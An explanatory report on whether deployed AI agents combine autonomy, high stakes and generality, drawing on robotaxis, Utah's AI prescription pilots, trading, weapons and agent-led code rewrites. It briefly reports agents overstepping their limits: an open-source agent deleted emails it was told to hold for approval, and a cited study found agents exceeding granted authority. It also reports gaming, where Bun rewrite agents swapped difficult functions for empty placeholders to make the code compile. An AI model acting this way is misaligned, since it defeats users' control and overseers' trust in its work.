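# Do any deployed AI agents combine autonomy, high-stakes tasks and generality?

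## What would count as an autonomous, high-stakes and general AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to reach a goal, choosing and taking actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the well-known products appeared or gained their agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Some agents act without a person approving what they do, some do work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and some take on many kinds of task. It is less clear whether any agent in real use does all three.

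The combination matters because people keep more control over a system that lacks one of the properties. If a general agent needs approval before every serious step, the person who approves decides whether it goes ahead. A driverless taxi acts alone where lives are at risk, but it does only one job, so its makers can test it against the hazards of that job. A system with all three properties could take over an entire consequential job, including tasks nobody thought to list beforehand, with no person to catch its errors before they took effect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, connect generality with the replacement of human labour and warn that general agents may carry risks from one domain into another. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risks to people grow with autonomy, as users cede control.

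### Agents and chatbots

Researchers and companies do not agree on what an agent is. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, which stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a more mechanical criterion, that an agent runs in a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Ordinary automated workflows and single prompts to a chatbot lack that loop.

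*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot usually does damage when a user acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote. The index documents 30 widely used products. Its criteria for inclusion are a low but sensible minimum: a product had to have write access to a computer, choose its own tools, and manage at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

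A test for all three properties has to combine criteria that the literature mostly treats separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closest to doing this. They grade agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality, each on a scale with a maximum of 5. In April 2025 they gave Waymo's driverless car 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model equipped with tools, got 3 for all three. That model is long out of date, but the comparison still illustrates the problem, because the car scored higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. Deciding whether an agent has all three properties also requires thresholds, so each condition below has a lenient threshold and a strict one.

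### Autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person approving or checking its actions before they take effect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most usable scale, which grades an agent by the role left to its user. The paper illustrates the scale with a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

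| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of them. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and consults the user on direction. The user can comment, pause it and ask for changes. |
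| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone. It turns to the user only for obstacles, such as a missing password, or for sign-off on consequential actions. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Because only the role changes, autonomy on this scale is a design decision. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a weak one run unattended. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intended action. Agency grows with the tools an agent has. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background, has high autonomy and little agency.

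*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) instead defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of tasks that it can finish end to end with acceptable reliability. This definition helps a manager decide what to delegate, but it measures what an agent could do unsupervised rather than what people have let it do, which is what matters for a question about deployments.

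The user-role scale needs two adjustments. First, Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, but here only a person counts, since an agent whose payments a second model approves has no human check. Second, the levels describe products, but one product can span several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent anywhere from L2 to L4, and they found browser agents that run freely but stop for authentication and payments. Such agents are autonomous except at the most consequential step. The lenient threshold therefore applies to the consequential action itself, which must take effect without anyone approving it first. A person may still supervise from a distance, and the agent may hand back cases it cannot resolve. The strict threshold is L5 for the whole job, with no approvals and no handing back. Both thresholds allow an audit afterwards.

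Two 2026 publications seem to contradict each other on whether fully autonomous agents are in use, but both can be right because scales define full autonomy differently. Lassiter and Bent, citing earlier work, write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues rate several products on the market at up to L5. The top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight or control, whereas the top level of Feng's requires only that the user take no part in the task at hand.

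### Stakes

A high-stakes task is one in which a single plausible error can cause serious injury, large financial loss or irreversible damage. An error is plausible if the kind of system doing the task could make it in ordinary operation, without a freak chain of events. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Narayanan uses the consequences of errors to explain where agents work well and where they do not.

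The stakes of a task depend on at least three things: the size of the possible loss, whether anyone can reverse it, and how soon somebody notices. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* separates the first two. Its examples of high stakes include access to sensitive financial data, changes to critical code and work that affects a person's health. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. Singapore's IMDA, the regulator that wrote the country's guidance on agents, also lists reversibility as a risk factor, along with the scope of an agent's actions and the agent's autonomy.

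Detection time gets less attention. TinyFish, a vendor, lists it alongside reversibility and "blast radius" (how much an error affects), and observes that a mistake in an internal report can go unnoticed for days, while customers immediately flag one in a reply to them. This is commercial advice without data, but the reasoning is sound, because an error repeats more often the longer it goes undetected. An agent that misreads a tax rule on one invoice costs its owner very little, but the same misreading on every invoice for three months may cause a serious loss, even if no single payment was large.

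Irreversibility should count toward high stakes only when the loss is also large. Nobody can unsend an email about lunch, but that does no harm. A very large error can also be mostly reversible, as when an administrator restores a company's deleted main database from a recent backup. Under a literal reading of Partnership on AI's lists, almost any email assistant would count as high-stakes, because it reads private data and sends messages.

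Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale does not settle the matter either. It combines the strength of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in, which can be simulated, mediated by people, or physical. A bank transfer that an agent makes through a software interface fits none of these categories well, since no person carries it out and no object moves. Yet to illustrate a large difference in impact, they contrast an AI adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions. They accept that the scale needs refinement and suggest reversibility as a possible addition.

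A task meets the lenient threshold for stakes if an error could cause what the affected person or organisation would regard as a serious loss, such as a large payment to the wrong supplier, even if time and effort could repair it. Under the strict threshold, an error must be capable of causing death, serious injury or a loss that endangers the finances of those affected. The harm must also be impossible to repair at reasonable cost, and the error unlikely to be caught in time. Both thresholds depend on who is affected, since a $20,000 loss could ruin a household but would barely affect a large bank.

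### Generality

Generality is the range of unfamiliar tasks, across different kinds of work, that one system takes on without anyone rebuilding it for each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it on five levels: a single speciality (1), a set of closely related tasks (2), several domains that require different cognitive abilities (3), most human cognitive domains (4) and all human cognitive domains (5).

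These grades describe what a system can do, whether or not it is deployed to do it. Morris and colleagues, whose 2023 account of artificial general intelligence Lassiter and Bent summarise, set deployment aside because law, ethics and safety may hold it back. They wanted to credit a system with generality for its potential to replace labour, even if nobody used it that way. This report asks about deployed agents, so it judges generality by an agent's action space, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines as everything within the agent's reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. An agent that can only issue refunds inside a shop's customer service system is narrow, even if the same model can answer legal questions in a chat window and write software in a terminal.

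An agent's marketing does not show how general it is. Staufer and colleagues left coding-only products out of their index but included Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises as a coding agent, because it can perform general-purpose tasks through code.

A system meets the lenient threshold if it handles varied and partly unforeseen tasks within one broad line of work, such as software engineering or company finance. To meet the strict threshold, the product as its owner has set it up must handle unfamiliar tasks across different kinds of work, at about grade 3 or above.

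The three conditions also have to hold in the same actions. An assistant that drafts contracts, signs them only after approval, and runs unattended only when it sorts newsletters has each property in some of its work, but it doesn't qualify because its high-stakes actions are supervised. The lenient reading requires only that a general agent take some high-stakes actions alone, while the strict reading also requires those unsupervised actions to span different kinds of work.

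### Deployed and authorised

A deployed agent does real work with real consequences, which rules out demonstrations, benchmarks and simulations. It doesn't have to be available to the public, since an agent that a bank uses privately can also lose the bank's money. Staufer and colleagues included only publicly available products in their index, which makes sense for a catalogue but is too narrow for this question.

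Authorisation needs more care, because agents sometimes act without permission. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post reporting other people's research, describes a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting emails, and she could not stop it from her phone. The post also cites a study in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2 per cent of test cases.

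While it ran, Yue's agent took actions of a kind that can be hard to reverse, without human approval. If such episodes counted, a malfunction would be enough to answer the report's question. They show how well controls hold, but little about how much organisations are willing to delegate to agents. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as a "budgeted privilege", which an organisation grants task by task within limits of money, expected loss and human attention. A deployment is authorised if the responsible organisation, or the owner of a private account, has knowingly allowed the agent to act unsupervised on the task in question, whether or not the agent is reliable.

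"Knowingly" will be hard to establish in some cases. In HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A manager who switches approval off for a stated kind of task has authorised the result, but an employee who gives an agent her work password against company policy has not. Broad permissions are less clear when nobody checked them closely enough to notice that they gave the agent access to the payment system. These meet the condition only on a lenient reading, if at all.

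### A thermostat, a chatbot and an invoice agent

A home thermostat meets even the strict threshold for autonomy, because it measures the temperature and switches the boiler on or off without anyone approving its decisions. But it does only one thing, by a fixed rule, and an error would probably cause nothing worse than a cold night. The stakes would be much higher if the same device controlled the temperature of a vaccine store.

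A chatbot that gives advice is the reverse case. It answers questions about medicine, law and car repair, and a wrong answer about a drug dose could kill someone. But it fails the autonomy condition because its advice has no effect until a person acts on it, even though that person may be too trusting or too ill to judge it.

An agent might read a company's incoming invoices, match them to orders and prepare the payments. If a clerk approves each payment, the agent is not autonomous in the relevant sense. If the company drops the approval for sums under $200, the agent is autonomous, but the stakes are low unless an error repeats unnoticed. If the company also removes the $200 limit, one misdirected payment could cause a serious loss and perhaps put a small firm out of business. The agent is still not general, because it only handles invoices. To meet the strict test, it would also have to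 do tasks such as renegotiating supply contracts, rewriting the payroll software and filing the tax return, without anyone rebuilding it for each task or approving the results. The same model might be used in all these cases, with different permissions from the company.

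## Which AI systems already act alone on high-stakes tasks, and how narrow are they?

Some AI systems already do work that can kill people or ruin a company, without anyone approving their actions first. Driverless taxis are the best-documented example. Trading programs and some weapons have worked this way for much longer, and at least one type of medical device gives a result that no clinician checks. In Utah, companies are testing AI that prescribes drugs, though doctors still check some of its work. Each system does a single job. Several are not agents in the full sense, because they do not choose among tools, but they show what organisations want in place before letting software act alone.

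### Driverless taxis

Alphabet's Waymo leads the American market for driverless taxis. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*) and serves 15 metropolitan areas in the United States (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

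A single error by a self-driving car can kill someone before anyone has time to intervene, so the service meets the strict threshold for stakes. Nobody approves a turn or a lane change before the car makes it, but the cars can signal people for help, so the service meets only the lenient threshold for autonomy.

Waymo's software keeps control of the steering and brakes while a remote assistant helps it. When the software cannot interpret a scene with enough confidence, for example where roadworks have closed a lane, it sends an assistant a question along with the car's camera views. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the software decides whether to follow it. The service still depends on these assistants. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars reached dark traffic lights at about the same time and requested confirmation before crossing. The requests arrived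 faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars stood still in the road. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, points out that the company needs teleoperators as well as vehicles to expand.

The cars also drive only on streets that Waymo's staff have mapped in detail, including lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. The software compares what its sensors detect with the map. Bloomberg's estimates of the service areas in September 2026, reported in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, were more than 900 square kilometres for Phoenix and 130 for Houston. A passenger cannot choose a destination outside the area. Engineers call the set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as the roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain.

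Waymo's crash record is unusually detailed, partly because federal rules require the company to report even minor collisions. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, by Waymo's count, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. The 95 per cent figure rests on few crashes, since the published numbers imply about 3, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

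The size of the advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, even those in which a human driver hit a Waymo car.

This is the company's own analysis, and the choice of benchmark matters. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 per cent that are not reported to the police. It does not adjust the rate for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers. The benchmarks exclude freeways, where Waymo started carrying passengers in late 2025, and Quartz (2026) notes analysts' caution that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. It is also too early to compare deaths, because at the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, Waymo's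 total mileage would produce only about three. The data are strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets they serve, but much weaker evidence about roads they have never driven.

After years of missed forecasts for self-driving cars, Waymo is growing quickly. In late October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) of robotaxi coverage in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). DiMauro reports that it plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. But Waymo is only doing the same job in more places and with more cars, which gives no reason to raise the low generality grade that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the car.

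### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah allows companies to test AI products under temporary exemptions from state rules. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists five medical pilots. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI may only renew prescriptions that a physician has already written. Nolla Health may assess new patients and start treatment for acne, and Expect Fitness may assess new patients and start them on physical therapy exercises.

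Doctronic's service went live in January 2026. Its software can renew 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It cannot change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Some errors could still be serious, because a drug that suited a patient last year may harm them if their kidneys have since failed. Utah has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them, and butalbital, a sedative that can lead to dependence.

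Doctronic's refills therefore meet the lenient threshold for stakes, but they did not meet the autonomy condition in the pilot's first phase. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare found that doctors were still approving every refill. The software may send a refill straight to a pharmacist only in the second phase.

The results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed 91 per cent of the time. If that physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of them considered the renewal appropriate. The software was also cautious. When it passed a case to a physician instead of recommending renewal, the physician considered this unnecessary 31 per cent of the time. According to slides from the State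 of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, so some disagreements probably reflect ordinary differences between doctors.

But agreement is an imperfect measure of safety. The reviewers judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a question it had failed to ask. They also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in about the first three months, but outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities.

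Many doctors objected. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which they had heard about only after it went live. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and officials later formed a working group with the board. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises an analysis by Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, who found that the pilot had meaningful safeguards but also pointed out how little evidence there was before the launch.

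Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than the refill pilots because the software diagnoses the patient and issues the first prescription. Patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The app calculates a severity score, and within 10 to 15 minutes it produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, as Sunil (2026) explains in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

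The app may prescribe only a short list of drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe oral drugs, including hormonal treatments and isotretinoin (Accutane), which can cause severe birth defects. Fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a known reason to avoid the drugs.

Utah removes the doctors' oversight in stages. The table compares the stages Nolla described in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) with those for Legion Health's psychiatric refills, reported in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

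| | Nolla Health: new acne prescriptions | Legion Health: psychiatric refills |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before anything goes out | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each prescription | First 250 requests, with one clinician for each |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 requests |
| Review of a sample | 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Continuing samples, plus audits after incidents |
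| Agreement with clinicians needed to advance | 95 per cent | More than 98 per cent at first, then 99 per cent |

Before moving to each new stage, Nolla must also have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The company announced the launch on 5 October 2026, so physicians cannot switch to reviewing only a sample of cases before 28 December. In early December, a physician must still review every case, either before or after the prescription goes out.

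The stakes are also low. Nolla chose acne partly because the condition is well understood and carries little risk, and most errors with these creams would result in irritated skin or some weeks of useless treatment. This pilot gives the software more of a doctor's work than the refill pilots do, but it barely meets even the lenient threshold for stakes, if at all. Utah intends this trade-off, and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

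Such caution has a statistical basis. If 500 patients in a row have no serious side effects, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the number of patients). Decades of experience with acne creams make up for the small sample. A pilot of the same size would provide much less evidence about the safety of an AI that started patients on heart drugs.

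Utah's programme is expanding faster than any product in it. The programme moved from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, and *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually operate without human review. But Nolla's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and forbids the company to use its exemption for any service outside its proposal. Doctronic hopes to add more drugs, possibly including injectable ones for diabetes, but so far the state has publicly reported only removals of drugs.

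Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, compared the refill pilot to giving a medical licence to something that is not human. The comparison is fair about responsibility but overstates the scope, because a licensed physician may treat almost any condition, while each Utah agreement covers one company, one product and one defined set of tasks.

### How a narrow task makes unsupervised use possible

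Utah's officials say they started with refills because "the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state plainly." IDx-DR, an older medical device now sold as LumineticsCore, shows why a narrow task helps. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The software reports its result without a clinician interpreting the images.

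The developer first limited what the software would receive. A staff member photographs each eye twice with a specified camera. The patient must be an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the software rejects images too poor to read. So before the device went on sale, the developer knew almost everything the software would have to handle. Waymo can list the streets its taxis will use, though nobody can list every scene they might meet there.

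When a system's inputs are limited, its errors fall into a few countable types. The eye test can miss the disease or raise a false alarm. In a trial with 900 patients at primary care clinics, it caught about 87 per cent of the cases that expert graders considered more than mild, and gave a negative result to about 90 per cent of the patients who did not have the disease at that level. Waymo similarly counts crashes per million miles. It would be much harder to calculate an error rate for an agent that did all the work of an office, because mistakes in a thousand emails, a supply contract and a payroll run have no common unit.

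The system also needs something safe to do when it finds a problem or cannot decide. Patients go to an eye specialist if their eye test is positive or the images remain unreadable, and otherwise return for another test in a year. The disease usually develops slowly, so the second test may catch what the first one missed. In Utah, refill software hands difficult cases to a physician, and a severe adverse event in the acne pilot brings back full physician review. A taxi's fallback is to stop, which is usually safe but can block a junction, as it did in San Francisco.

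A regulator can then judge the evidence. In the eye trial, the developer set minimum scores in advance, so the device could have failed. It passed, and the FDA authorised it for that one use. The same photographs might contain signs of glaucoma, but the device is not authorised to report them.

Since then, the FDA has cleared rival products for autonomous eye screening, including one that works with a handheld camera, so more clinics can offer the test. These products still look for diabetic eye disease. To have its software diagnose something else, a company must define the new inputs, measure the new errors and return to the regulator. This process is slow, but it gives people a chance to stop a bad new use before it reaches patients.

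### Trading and weapons

Financial firms and armed forces have stopped requiring human approval even where fewer of these conditions hold, mainly because people are too slow for the work.

A trading algorithm decides when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, often within milliseconds. People choose the strategy and the markets beforehand and set limits on orders, holdings and losses. Market prices can react to almost anything, so nobody can list the situations the program will meet, and the limits provide most of the protection. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 requires brokers to use automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes.

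Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had inadequate versions of such controls in 2012. Its staff installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth started sending unintended orders. The staff took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. The firm lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue from investors within days. This case meets even the strict threshold for stakes, since the loss threatened the firm's survival and nobody caught the error in time.

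Automated trading has since spread further into bonds and currencies, and some firms use machine learning to find patterns that no person specified, which gives their programs more freedom in choosing trades. But a program that can only place orders is still narrow, because it cannot do other tasks such as negotiating a loan or hiring staff.

Some weapons attack without a further human command, but people still make some of the decisions in advance. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has defended ships against missiles since 1980. In automatic mode, its radar detects an approaching object, its software judges from the object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires on threats without a further command. Engineers have defined what counts as a threat, and the crew decide when to switch the mode on. People decide less in advance with Israel's Harpy, a drone that carries a warhead.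 It circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into the source. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, but the weapon selects the particular radar and the moment of attack.

The scope of these weapons may be widening in a more troubling way than that of taxis or eye tests. Incoming missiles and military radars have signatures that few civilian objects share. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones whose software follows a target at the end of the flight, after jamming has cut the radio link. A human operator has usually picked the target by then. If armed forces let the software pick, it will have to distinguish soldiers from civilians by how they look and behave, which is far less clear-cut than recognising a radar signal. Armed forces also publish very little about individual attacks, so outsiders cannot count these weapons' errors as they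 can count Waymo's crashes.

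## What limits the stakes or the autonomy of general-purpose agents at work?

Driverless taxis, refill software and ships' guns can act alone partly because each does a single job. Companies also make heavy use of general-purpose agents, some of which run unattended for hours or days. In programming, formal mathematics and desk research, people can leave these agents alone because most errors are found before they do harm. In banks, hospitals, law firms and armed forces, where errors do more harm, a person usually makes the final decision.

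### Why errors in code are cheap

OpenAI's staff often leave Codex, the company's coding agent, working on a single task for more than six hours while they sleep. According to OpenAI, the agent repeatedly studies the program's logs and performance data, changes the code, restarts the program and tests it.

An agent can make many mistakes without hurting anyone, because it normally works on a copy. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now starts work 50% faster* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the agent changes the code and runs the project's tests in its own cloud development environment before uploading the result. It can then open a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the project's main code. Other people can inspect the proposal before they accept it.

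Programmers relied on most of these protections long before they had agents. A sandbox restricts the files and networks that a program can reach. Version control keeps every earlier state of the code, so an engineer can undo a bad change in seconds. Automated tests check that the software behaves as programmers expect, and many companies release new versions to volunteers first. But each protection has gaps. For example, version control cannot undo a password leak, and tests only find faults in behaviour that somebody thought to test.

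Mathematicians have a stronger check because an agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The program rejects wrong proofs, so an agent's failed attempts waste only computing time. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, if a definition of prime numbers accidentally included 1, the program could accept a proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

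Research reports have much weaker protection against errors. An agent may search and write for an hour without supervision, and its report changes nothing until somebody acts on it. But no program can reliably confirm that a source supports the sentence that cites it, so errors do little harm only if the reader opens the sources and checks.

### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is built on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5 to translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves much of the work of managing memory to the programmer, and as a result Bun repeatedly leaked memory and crashed. Rust's compiler, which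 turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems.

Bun's original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it. The agents took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the Rust code, two more looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the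 code was wrong. One of them found code that would have freed the same memory twice, although the compiler had accepted it.

The agents recorded 695 of these changes in the busiest hour, and nobody approved them one by one. Sumner monitored the output, and when he noticed a recurring mistake he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Within minutes of the start, agents that shared a folder were running commands that hid or discarded each other's unfinished work, so he banned the commands. When some agents later got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, he had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The development machine also crashed several times when tests filled its disk. Sumner lost some hours to these failures, but they didn't affect any users of Bun.

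The finished change added more than a million lines, too many for one person to read closely in the time available. Sumner's confidence came from several partial checks.

| Who or what checked | What the check covered | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewing agents for each change | Whether the Rust code behaved like the Zig code and followed the guide | Faults that agents running on the same model all tend to overlook |
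| The Rust compiler | Types and memory rules, with about 16,000 errors to fix at first | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| The test suite | More than 60,000 tests on Linux, and similar numbers on macOS and Windows | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Sumner | The reviewing agents' work, much of the code, and whether the tests were really running | Faults in code he did not read |

On 14 May, after the tests had passed on all six versions of the supported operating systems, Sumner tried the program himself and merged the new code into the main project. An error could have reached users from that day, because anyone who then installed Bun's experimental "canary" build received the Rust version, according to Vanek. But those users had chosen to test unfinished software.

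The new Bun reached more people 34 days later, on 17 June, when Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that ran on it. People who updated Claude Code had not volunteered to test it. In July, the programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, although Bun's latest stable release was still the Zig version. Willison (2026) concluded that the rewrite was already running on millions of devices. Bun's other users did not get it in a stable release until 20 August, when Bun (2026) announced version 1.4.

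By July, Sumner had counted 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One arose because a necessary instruction was inside a type of safety check that Rust leaves out of the finished product. Without the instruction, a feature that refreshes web pages during development stopped working in some projects. The fault did not appear in the version that programmers use for debugging. Another fault cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some projects exceeded the new limit.

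Faults like these are a nuisance, but users can go back to the previous version. A security hole would be much worse, because Bun runs on developers' computers and company servers, often with access to passwords and customer data. So the stakes were low while the agents worked and rose when the code was released. Between the merge and the release, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review. It now also feeds random inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock to find crashes. Claude proposes fixes for these crashes, and people review them.

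Sumner decided whether to merge the code, so the agents' autonomy ended there. The project still nearly met the lenient thresholds for autonomy, stakes and generality. The agents planned, wrote, reviewed and debugged a large program, which is varied work within one field, and a bad release could have caused serious losses. If Sumner had let them merge and release the code as soon as the tests passed, they would have taken the consequential step without a person's approval.

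Not every software project can expect the same result, because Bun's agents had an unusually good standard to work to. The old program showed what the new one should do in almost any situation, and its tests were in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on both versions. Paul Dix, a programmer quoted by Willison, thinks this objection undersells the achievement, since people can build such a verification system for other projects too. He is probably right about many of them, but building one takes skill and knowledge of what the software should do. In older systems, much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads or in other programs that depend on the code. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, warns that unsupervised agents working on such systems may produce something that "works" but has the wrong design and brittle tests.

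A Claude Code plugin for modernising old software addresses part of this problem. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes how the user first approves a plan, and the plugin later runs the old and new programs on identical inputs and compares the results. The plugin also inserts deliberate defects to check whether the tests catch them, because a test suite that misses a known fault is weak evidence that the rest of the program is correct.

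### GitHub's slower port

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, moved the program that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript to Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Coding agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines for roughly $120,000. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, writes that Stephen Toub drove the work, but teammates built some of the connecting software and reviewed the code. GitHub's publicity left out the teammates, crediting one engineer and a team of agents.

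GitHub converted its program in stages, whereas Sumner replaced everything in one merge. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub used 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Smaller steps make it easier to find the cause of a fault, but these pull requests still averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and Jovanović notes that no human read all of the Rust code.

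Converting a program in stages can expose users to errors sooner, because a company that keeps shipping may include converted parts before the whole is finished. The command-line version of Copilot already ran on the Rust program by 28 August (GitHub, 2026). *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft similarly moved Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, from Python to Rust while the service was live. GitHub's agents, like Bun's, failed the autonomy condition because people decided what to merge. In both cases, those people relied heavily on tests because they could not read everything.

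### Who approves consequential work

Office agents can access much more than code. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user asking Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office tasks, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and files the claim in the employer's system. If the system rejects a hotel bill, the agent might ask permission to check the expenses policy, then continue.

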